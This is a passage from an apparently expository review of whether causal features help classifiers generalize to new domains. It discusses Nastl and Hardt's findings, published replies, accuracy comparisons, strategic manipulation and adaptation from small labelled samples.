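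Nastl and Hardt tested the robustness of these results with another 460,000 models. They moved single features between groups and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, removing the feature that records which skill the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, although this feature is clearly a cause of the outcome.

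They question whether the theory's assumptions are realistic for data of this kind, but do not dispute the theory itself. One of their reasons is that causal relations can vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. If the equation for $Y$ differs between domains, even the full set of causes of $Y$ is not invariant.

They also state that using every feature is right when domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, because the best classifier in one domain is then also the best in the others. Under this condition, stabilized classification would count the set of all features as invariant, and a correct search would keep every useful feature.

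### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the causal features in these tasks were not stable. They examined the three tasks with the largest gap between models using causal features and models using all features. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome varied most between domains. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were hidden common causes, and they criticise the study for not checking stability before selecting features.

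They add a small simulation in which causal features win. The outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the others, and $s$ is 1 in training. With $s = 1$ in testing, a regression on all features does better, and with $s = -1$, a regression on $x$ alone does. One can work out where the ranking changes. If $x$ and $r$ are independent with mean zero, $b^\top r$ has variance $v$ and the noise has variance 1, the expected squared errors are $1 + (1-s)^2 v$ with all features and $1 + s^2 v$ with $x$ alone. They are equal at $s = 1/2$, so the other features remain worth using until their relation to the outcome has lost half its strength.

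As printed, the equation makes $r$ a cause of $y$ with a changing effect, so the simulation illustrates instability in general rather than the manipulation of an effect. The criticism of the labels is stronger. It concerns a step that stabilized classification handles differently, because the method tests whether relations are stable and doesn't require knowing which features are causes.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the results to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between domains. For food stamps, one such cause could be a state's economic policy, which may affect both household income and who receives the benefit. They repeated the comparison on eight of the data sets. The table gives average percentage accuracy in new domains. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst training group, and VREx penalises differences in loss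 between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The most accurate method, XGBoost, gains almost 7 points when the arguably causal features are added and only 0.3 more when the rest are added. Three of the five methods do slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features. These averages come from a few random, untuned settings of each method, so small differences mean little. They still suggest that most of the advantage in Nastl and Hardt's study comes from using more than a very strict list of causes.

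If Reddy and colleagues are right, stabilized classification has a serious problem. When the environment changes a hidden cause of $Y$, no set of observed features can block the path from the environment through that cause to $Y$, so usually no subset is invariant. The hidden background light in the tunnel did not cause this problem, because it apparently did not differ between the environments. Reddy and colleagues recommend learning relations specific to each environment and adding features that indicate the hidden cause. Their evidence for hidden causes is indirect. They show that the features, the outcome and the relation between them all differ across domains, but a change in the eligibility rules for food stamps could produce much of the same pattern.

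*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) applies a classifier that tests for invariance to six data sets, using Nastl and Hardt's labels for which features are causal. When models could use ten features, this classifier picked more causal features in four of the six data sets than the same kind of classifier without the test. This suggests that invariance tests can detect something causal in such data. But the comparison covers only which features the models chose, so it is not evidence against the finding that causal features predict worse.

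### Ordinary shifts and deliberate manipulation

The light tunnel and Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks give opposite rankings, but they involve different changes. The follower in the light tunnel looked for the change that would mislead the classifier most, whereas nobody in the 16 tasks chose their features in response to the classifier. People in another state differ in many ways, most of them moderate, and a feature that is an effect of the outcome often still helps predict it.

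The strength of the change matters as much as whether it is deliberate. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only after a strong shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar pattern for medical data with artificially added correlations. Methods designed for new domains significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the misleading correlation was extreme. In that case, ordinary training did worse than chance once the correlation reversed, but the specialised methods still fell far short of what a model could achieve by ignoring the correlation.

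Deliberate manipulation makes extreme changes more likely, because people have a reason to look for features that are easy to change and strongly affect the prediction. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that causal classifiers are more robust in this situation and also give people better incentives. But accidental changes can also be severe, and some manipulation is too difficult to be common. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention that causal methods may help predict hospital mortality when the clinical information system changes.

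If future domains will resemble past ones, an analyst can hold out some past domains and test whether all features or an invariant subset predicts better on them. For the kinds of data that Nastl and Hardt studied, all features will usually predict better. If people will instead respond to a new classifier, records from before deployment don't show how, so the analyst has to rely on knowledge of which features people can change, or on an experiment.

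Stabilized classification doesn't distinguish harmless instability from dangerous instability, and this matters most in large data sets. Suppose that, among people with the same features, the outcome occurs in 30.0 percent of cases in one state and 30.6 percent in another. With 100,000 people from each state, a test gives a p-value of about 0.0035 and rejects the subset, although using it would barely reduce accuracy. In surveys of this size, the method could discard every useful subset because of differences too small to matter. None of these studies ran stabilized classification on the 16 tasks, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

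A small labelled sample from the new environment can help to decide between candidate subsets. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, analyse this for linear regression. An analyst has $K$ candidate subsets, plenty of training data, and $n$ labelled cases from the new environment. They prove that the analyst can benefit from the candidates if the best one beats the others there by a margin of at least the order of

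$$\frac{\log K}{n}.$$

If the margin is smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. Simple cross-validation may need a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which, ignoring constants, is 0.1 with 100 labelled cases instead of roughly 0.01. Kostin and colleagues therefore use a more careful procedure that combines the candidates' predictions. They also show that large shifts produce large margins, so a few labelled cases are most useful when the environment has changed a lot.

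The theory assumes that the new environment stays the same while the analyst adapts to it. This is reasonable for a hospital that adopts a classifier from elsewhere. But a follower may respond to the new classifier by changing different features, and the labelled cases would then describe an environment that no longer exists.
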